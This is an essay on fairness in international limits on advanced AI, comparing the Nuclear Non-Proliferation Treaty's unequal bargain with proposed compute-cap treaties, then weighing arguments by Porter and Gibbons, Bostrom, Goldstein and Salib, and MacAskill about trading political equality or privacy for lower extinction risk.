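The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known agreement that gives countries unequal rights to make everyone safer. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, regardless of how careful or peaceful its government is. That covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which first tested a bomb in 1964. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections.

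The treaty offers the other members two things in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits states with the technology to helping them. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and on ending the arms race "at an early date", without setting a deadline.

India tested its first device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cutoff for recognised nuclear powers, and has never joined the treaty. After India tested again in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Singh objected that the five powers treated nuclear weapons as essential to their own security while denying that other states could need them. India objected to this inequality, and in 1988 it had proposed that every state give up nuclear weapons by 2010. Because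 the cutoff is a past date, no state can escape the burden by behaving well, just as no person can escape a burden that depends on year of birth.

Most governments joined the nuclear treaty despite its unequal duties, largely because a country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have one either. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined in 1991. A government can believe both that the treaty makes its people safer than no treaty would and that a treaty with equal duties would have been fairer.

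The five states promised to disarm, but all still have nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in the mid-2020s, but more because the Cold War ended than because of Article VI. China is building more weapons, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must complete disarmament negotiations as well as start them. None of the five has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

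States have kept the promise of peaceful technology somewhat better. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members use nuclear methods in medicine, farming and power generation. But after India's 1974 test, the countries that export nuclear technology tightened their rules on enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for reactors or for bombs. In 2008 the same exporters made an exception for India and allowed civilian nuclear trade with it, which gave a country that had rejected the treaty's duties much of what the treaty offers its members.

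The ban on new nuclear states has been the most successful part of the treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty has therefore provided much of the safety that justified its inequality, although the states it favours have done much less of what they promised in return.

### Proposals for an AI treaty

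Proposals to halt or cap AI development by treaty differ in how closely they copy this bargain.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft agreement in 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training any model with more than $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in facilities open to monitoring. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose instead that a single multinational consortium build advanced AI while its members ban all other advanced development. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposes a club of states that would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

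| Proposal | Who could build the most advanced AI | What other states would get |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Nobody | The same cap as the leaders, and less danger |
| Multinational consortium | One joint institution | A share of the benefits, if they sign |
| *Chips for Peace* | Developers in member states, under safety rules | A share of the benefits, especially for states that would otherwise get little |

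The first proposal is the most equal on paper, and it would restrict the leading companies and countries most. It could still create a permanent upper class of states. If states could keep using models they had trained before the treaty, a country might keep a model trained with $10^{27}$ operations, a thousand times as many as any newcomer would be allowed to use. The date of signature would then divide states as 1 January 1967 does in the nuclear treaty. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring the owners of such models to share access to them or retire them.

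The consortium removes the rivalry between national developers but puts enormous power in one institution. Whether this arrangement is fair to Kenya depends on who can join, who appoints the managers and who can overrule them. Hausenloy and colleagues promise that the consortium will distribute the benefits equitably among signatories, but leave the politics and detailed enforcement rules to others.

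*Chips for Peace* is closest to the nuclear bargain, and its name echoes President Eisenhower's 1950s "Atoms for Peace" programme. Its leading members could keep building under common rules, so other states would depend on their promise to share, much as members of the nuclear treaty depend on Articles IV and VI. It is probably also the easiest of the three for the leaders to accept.

A treaty body that capped compute would have to keep lowering the cap, a problem the nuclear treaty mostly avoids. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb has changed fairly little, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If the compute needed halved every year, 50,000 chips could do three years from now what takes 400,000 today. Each cut to the cap would reopen the argument about who must give up what. Chips also have far more peaceful uses than enriched uranium,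 so a low cap takes more from people who would never build anything dangerous.

### What could make an unequal limit acceptable

The most direct way to compensate countries for a limit on owning chips is to give them shared access to compute. Suppose a treaty put 10 million chips under inspection and reserved 5% of them for countries with no leading developer. Those countries would share 500,000 chips for medicine, farming, local languages and safety research. But if all the chips were in Virginia, the American government could cut off other countries' access overnight, and if they were in Nairobi, the Kenyan government could seize them. Placing the chips in several regional centres under international inspectors would reduce both risks, provided someone also paid for electricity and staff.

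A vote protects countries from changes they can't foresee when they sign a treaty. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states are also the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, so each can veto penalties against itself. An AI treaty could require two majorities to change the cap, one among states with leading developers and one among the rest. This would prevent the leading states from raising the cap for their own benefit and the rest from outvoting the countries whose cooperation the treaty needs. African states would need their own experts to use such a vote well. The safety institute and the tests in more than 25 African languages that Segun and colleagues propose would cost little compared with a large data centre.

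The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, applied its limits first to the countries that used the most. Developing countries with low consumption got an extra ten years, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund to help them switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The comparison with AI chips is imperfect, because industry found substitutes for most of the chemicals and no army gained an advantage by keeping them.

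An AI treaty could follow the same order, with a cap that binds the leading countries from the first day and lets other countries grow until they reach it. A general fear of accidents is no reason to forbid Brazil to build models that the leading countries may build, because if those models aren't safe enough, the leading countries shouldn't build them either. Justifying a lower cap for some countries would require evidence of a particular danger there, such as a government that smuggles chips or plans to make weapons.

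The leaders might still break their promises, as the nuclear powers arguably have. Other states could threaten to leave the treaty and build dangerous models, but carrying out that threat would endanger their own people too. Those states would do better to ask the leaders for a deposit of money or chips, which the treaty body would release to them if the leaders missed a deadline.

They could also insist on an end date. The nuclear treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons lost their best chance to demand disarmament in exchange for renewal. An AI treaty that had to be renewed every ten years would preserve that kind of bargaining power, but the members might one day fail to agree, and the limits would then lapse for everyone.

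## Giving up political equality or privacy to lower the risk of extinction

A treaty on chips would determine which countries may build advanced AI. Two arguments from philosophy would affect people's lives more directly if governments acted on them. One implies that a just society might not have to give its citizens equal votes, and the other that governments might need to watch everyone all the time. Both start from the nearly universal wish to avoid a catastrophe.

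### Porter and Gibbons's case against requiring democracy

Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they couldn't favour themselves. He imagined representatives, or "parties", choosing in an "original position" behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties don't know their own class, race, gender, talents, religion or conception of the good, but they do know general facts about psychology, economics and the natural sciences. Rawls argued that they would choose two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, including an equal vote. The second allows economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the worst-off gain as much as possible.

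In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that the parties have reason to drop the equal vote from these requirements. Their argument, published in 2024, has five steps:

1. The parties don't know which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed.
2. Every generation wants its predecessors to have guarded against existential catastrophe, because the dead and the permanently oppressed can't use their rights or pursue any conception of the good.
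3. It is doubtful that democracy always minimises this risk.
4. Some liberal but non-democratic system might do better, and people could find out only by trying it.
5. The parties therefore have reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice.

The third step relies on research about voters and politicians. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter has little reason to study policy or give up comfortable but mistaken beliefs. Politicians who face re-election would rather deliver benefits that voters will soon notice than protect against a disaster that may be a century away.

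Porter and Gibbons call their alternative "political experimentalism", which would let a society try epistocracy, which gives more power to citizens who know more about politics, or lottocracy, which chooses legislators by lot. The society would still have to respect freedom of conscience, fair opportunity and everything else in Rawls's two principles, so an ordinary dictatorship would remain unjust.

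They don't claim to know that democracy does worse than these systems, or that the parties should reject it all things considered. They also leave aside what they regard as Rawls's most important argument for the equal vote, that it supports citizens' self-respect.

To defend the step from doubt to rejection, Porter and Gibbons imagine a man who must bet on several kinds of horse race without time to inspect the horses. He sees a colt limp past with three legs in casts, and reasonably doubts that it will win every race. But a requirement of justice doesn't have to be the best option by every measure. Courts that presume innocence let some dangerous people go free, and few people infer that justice might not require the presumption. The same doubt would also apply to other rights, since nobody knows that freedom of conscience minimises existential risk either. Porter and Gibbons accept that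 similar arguments might count against more of Rawls's requirements.

### Testing the argument against Rawls

Rawls gave the basic liberties priority over other social goals, holding that they "can be restricted only for the sake of liberty" (quoted in Taylor, *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty*). In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), he explains that a government may not take the vote from a group on the grounds that its members might block policies the economy needs.

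Porter and Gibbons try to satisfy this rule. They argue that citizens with less political power might get better protection for their lives and other liberties in return, so losing one liberty would help secure the rest. This is the right kind of argument for Rawls, but it needs evidence that citizens would be better protected, and in the third step they offer only a doubt about democracy. They could reply that the experiments they want to permit would produce this evidence, but those experiments would take away people's equal votes before anyone had the evidence.

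Rawls also considered whether grave danger can justify suspending a political liberty. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of American Communist leaders using a formula from Judge Learned Hand. If $p$ is the probability of an evil, $G$ its gravity and $B$ the harm done by restricting speech, the formula permits the restriction when

$$pG > B.$$

Rawls objected that this formula treats free political speech as one more item to weigh, and no longer requires the danger to be imminent. The formula leaves little protection when the danger is extinction. If extinction is a billion times as bad as a restriction, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it is more than enough to justify the restriction.

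Rawls would allow restrictions on speech only in a constitutional crisis so severe that democratic institutions, including their emergency procedures, could not work. He concluded that the United States, which held elections even during its Civil War, had never faced such a crisis. He also imagined a democracy that begins to give up its nuclear weapons while a hostile power keeps its own. He wrote that this could be very dangerous, but that the danger did not affect whether citizens could debate the decision or whether the government had to carry it out. He was not writing about the right to vote, but the example suggests that he would let voters make even a decision that might end in nuclear war.

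The priority of liberty applies only under what Rawls called reasonably favourable conditions, in which a society has the wealth, culture and institutions to make the liberties effective. Someone might object that conditions are never favourable while humanity could go extinct, so Rawls's principles don't apply and the argument doesn't bear on them. Porter and Gibbons reply that Rawls thought the United States met the condition, although he knew about the risk of nuclear war. They are right, but this also counts against them, because Rawls still gave the equal vote priority and so evidently didn't think such a risk was enough to remove that priority.

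Another difficulty is that Rawls's ideal theory assumes citizens are generally willing to follow the principles they have chosen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains. Porter and Gibbons correctly point out that such citizens could still be ignorant and short-sighted. But the same assumption means that rulers won't abuse their extra power, so the argument includes democracy's main weakness and leaves out that of its rivals.

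Gibbons, in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, accepts that epistocracy arguably creates a serious risk of abuse, which may outweigh any benefits. *One Person, at Least One Vote?* treats such a risk as a practical reason against giving some citizens extra votes, not as a reason to think extra votes are unjust in themselves. That may be right about ideal justice, but a legislature has to consider what officials would actually do.

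Porter and Gibbons base their argument on asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics rather than AI. The parties may use only well-established, uncontroversial general facts, and Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that people dispute whether misaligned AI is an existential risk at all. But they also cite Ord's estimate of the total existential risk, and AI accounts for more than half of it.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Porter and Gibbons. Christiano defends a view that would answer them in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, though he is responding to other critics. He argues that an equal say is valuable in itself because it publicly treats citizens as equals. On this view, even an epistocracy that made better decisions would wrong the people whose voting power it reduced, although that wrong might be smaller than the harm it prevented.

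### What an experiment could show, and who would lose votes

Nobody can compare the extinction risks of political systems by counting extinctions. If one system carries a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and another 0.2%, their chances of surviving a century are about 90% and 82%, so both would probably look equally safe. A country's record is also poor evidence about its own system, because a catastrophe that began abroad would kill its people too. Porter and Gibbons accept that researchers would instead have to look at how well a system handles complex, long-term problems in general.

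Democracy does fairly well in existing comparisons. Porter and Gibbons don't deny that today's democracies outperform today's authoritarian states, but they attribute much of the difference to liberal institutions such as individual rights, and say a liberal epistocracy might do better than either. They also doubt that reforms such as a constitutional duty to future generations, or an ombudsman to enforce it, would be enough, arguing that voters who cared more about the future could be just as badly informed about it.

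An experiment with unequal votes would be hard to end, because the people with the most reason to end it would have the least power to do so. This matters even to someone who cares only about existential risk, since Porter and Gibbons count permanent worldwide oppression as an existential catastrophe. In an invented example, democracy carries a 1% risk of extinction and a 0.1% risk of permanent tyranny over some period. Epistocracy cuts the first risk to 0.7% but raises the second to 0.5%, so total existential risk, as Porter and Gibbons define it, rises from 1.1% to 1.2%.

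An epistocracy would also redistribute power between social groups. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 adults are graduates, and 60% of graduates pass a test of political knowledge, compared with 20% of everyone else. If only those who pass can vote, graduates would have 180 of the 320 votes, or 56%, although they are 30% of adults. A sect that avoids higher education would also lose influence, even if the test had nothing to do with religion. In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, Gibbons reports a related objection: knowledgeable people may have other characteristics that make their decisions worse.

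Lottocracy is easier to defend because everyone can have the same chance of selection. It gives up the equal vote, but it doesn't rank citizens by competence.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If anyone could have built a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, Bostrom thinks cities would have become uninhabitable even with strict surveillance and harsh punishments.

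The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law;
- no global body can reliably solve problems that require countries to cooperate, especially where national security is at stake;
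- people and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or something equally bad, so it need not involve extinction.

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive such inventions would require far stronger preventive policing to deal with individuals who could cause mass destruction, and far stronger global governance to deal with states that might start a ruinous war or refuse to limit a shared danger. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck. Software would monitor the constant recording from its cameras and microphones and pass anything suspicious to human officers.

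He presents this as one consideration among several and doesn't recommend building the system. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that such powers could help a totalitarian government take and keep control. He writes that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key.

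This protection would burden some people much more than others. Suppose that 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning mass murder. Software that catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 800 for every plotter. Officers would probably stop chemists, recent immigrants and members of secretive sects more often than office workers with predictable habits.

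Even without mistakes, constant recording would burden some ways of life more than others. A believer who confesses to a priest, or an activist who meets other dissidents, needs privacy more than someone happy to live in public. A rule that everyone must wear a tag would therefore affect people unequally, just as a ban on candles would fall hardest on congregations that use them in worship. Stronger global governance adds another problem for dissenters, who today can sometimes escape a persecuting government by fleeing to another country. If all countries answered to one authority, they might have nowhere to go.

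### Can survival come first without taking sides?

Bostrom argues that even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He is probably right about most of them. But this shows only that people would give up some privacy to avoid a very large danger. A strict ranking of survival above all other values would require them to accept any loss of freedom for even the smallest reduction in risk.

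Someone might reject that ranking and accept a slightly higher risk of extinction to keep her privacy and an equal say in government, much as mountaineers risk their lives to reach a summit. A state that insisted on the strict ranking would have to judge her conception of the good mistaken, so it would fail the test of neutrality of justification. A state wouldn't have to make that judgment if it treated survival as a very weighty reason and asked how much risk each measure removed.

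A defender of putting survival first could reply that a society can later restore privacy and other values it has given up, but only if it survives. This is a good reason to accept a temporary loss, but a much weaker reason to accept one that could become permanent.

Porter and Gibbons avoid part of the difficulty by including permanent oppression alongside extinction in their definition. More people can accept the aim of avoiding both, but that aim no longer settles what to do when a measure makes one less likely and the other more likely. In their chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that people will respond to existential risk in ways that harm humanity overall. They want researchers to be open about the moral and factual assumptions behind their advice, and to make judgments about risk more democratic.

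### Markets and democracy as the alternative

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think familiar institutions can handle much of what worries longtermists. In *Liberalism Forever*, published in August 2026, they argue that democratically governed markets remain the best way to manage even a far future with transformative AI and space settlements. They compare pessimists about that future with Marx, who noticed real problems in industrial capitalism but didn't foresee how liberal societies would adapt.

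They respond to the problem of voters' ignorance by arguing that voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, only to notice when things are going badly and remove the government. This works well for policies whose failures people live through, including oppressive surveillance, but badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to vote the government out.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that democratic leaders have more reason to provide public goods, which benefit everyone. A ruler who has a billion dollars to spend and needs 100 supporters can give each $10 million. A leader who needs 50 million votes could offer each voter only $20, so she will do better to spend the money on something they can all use. Protection against catastrophe is a public good, although voters may not reward a leader for preventing a disaster they never see.

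Goldstein and Salib draw a different lesson from the vulnerable world hypothesis. If technology lets ordinary citizens threaten the state, leaders will have more reason to share wealth with them, and democracy lets leaders credibly promise to keep doing so. Sharing wealth might prevent a revolt by the poor, but it wouldn't stop the few people in Bostrom's scenario who would destroy civilisation whatever anyone offered them.

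They criticize two longtermist proposals more sharply. One is the long reflection, which Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what a good future would be, perhaps for centuries, before doing anything irreversible. The other is viatopia, an intermediate state of society on track for a future close to the best possible, which MacAskill sets out in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). The long reflection is one version of viatopia.

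Goldstein and Salib object that a long reflection might need illiberal rules. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, and change on that scale would outpace the debate. Keeping society still long enough for the debate might require bans on AI development and space settlement. They add that if a long reflection only means that people should keep debating their values, liberal societies already do that.

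One worry about viatopia comes from MacAskill's formal definition, under which a society counts as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. In a hypothetical example, a small group's seizure of power would have a 20% chance of reaching the 50% mark, while keeping markets and democracy would reach 45% for certain. The coup has an expected value of 10%, assuming that it achieves nothing if it fails, but it is the only option with any chance of producing a viatopia. It is unclear which option viatopians would recommend.

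A defender of viatopia can answer that the definition describes a goal and doesn't require anyone to gamble everything on reaching it. MacAskill warns against designing a utopia, because past utopias now look terrible. He wants conditions that are useful no matter which future people choose, like the goods Rawls thought everyone wants. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk, so survival is one aim among several. He also wants to keep many futures open and help better arguments win. He thinks solving problems one at a time won't be enough when superintelligence raises many at once, because people will have to decide whether to speed AI up for its benefits or slow it down for safety.

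Goldstein and Salib accept that many of MacAskill's practical proposals are liberal, including protection against coups that use AI. Their objection has more force against another item on his list, making the new arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Constitutions also provide some of that stability, but a government could use the same aim to justify suppressing opponents who wanted to overturn the arrangements.

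*Liberalism Forever* isn't fully neutral either, because Goldstein and Salib strongly favour futures with far more and far richer people than today. Someone who hopes for a small, stable society might prefer the long reflection, whose burden would fall mostly on people who want growth and settlement in space.

### Safeguards on emergency powers

Scholars disagree about whether even a real emergency justifies exceptional powers. *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (Mittiga, 2025) responds to Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace, who argue that climate change could never justify authoritarian emergency powers, partly because such powers are inherently dangerous. A government that claims exceptional powers to prevent a catastrophe could still limit the damage in several ways.

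Narrow powers would leave most people unaffected. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. These measures would burden some researchers but wouldn't require anyone to wear a camera. Bostrom considers them partial because they protect only against dangers that someone has already identified. For broader surveillance, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use and showing officials only the information they need.

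Expiry dates make a government justify its powers again. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which it can do for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the members, and later ones need 60%. Expiry dates suit a crisis that will end, but a technology that stays dangerous could give the government a reason to keep renewing its powers forever. As with a pause on AI, each renewal should depend on fresh evidence, including evidence that no milder measure would work as well.

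Courts can check that evidence, but secrecy makes this difficult. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, publishing the reason for a ban would tell people how to make them. A judge could still examine the evidence in private and hear a lawyer with security clearance argue against the government. That would be better than the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, for which the government published neither its evidence nor its standard. Judges can also defer too much when officials warn of disaster, as Rawls thought they had in *Dennis*.

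Unequal voting needs a further safeguard, because a legislature elected under the new rules could keep renewing them. If a country tried an epistocracy, it could require a referendum every few years in which every adult had one vote. The old system would return automatically unless a majority chose to continue the experiment, so the people who had lost voting power would have an equal say in whether to get it back.
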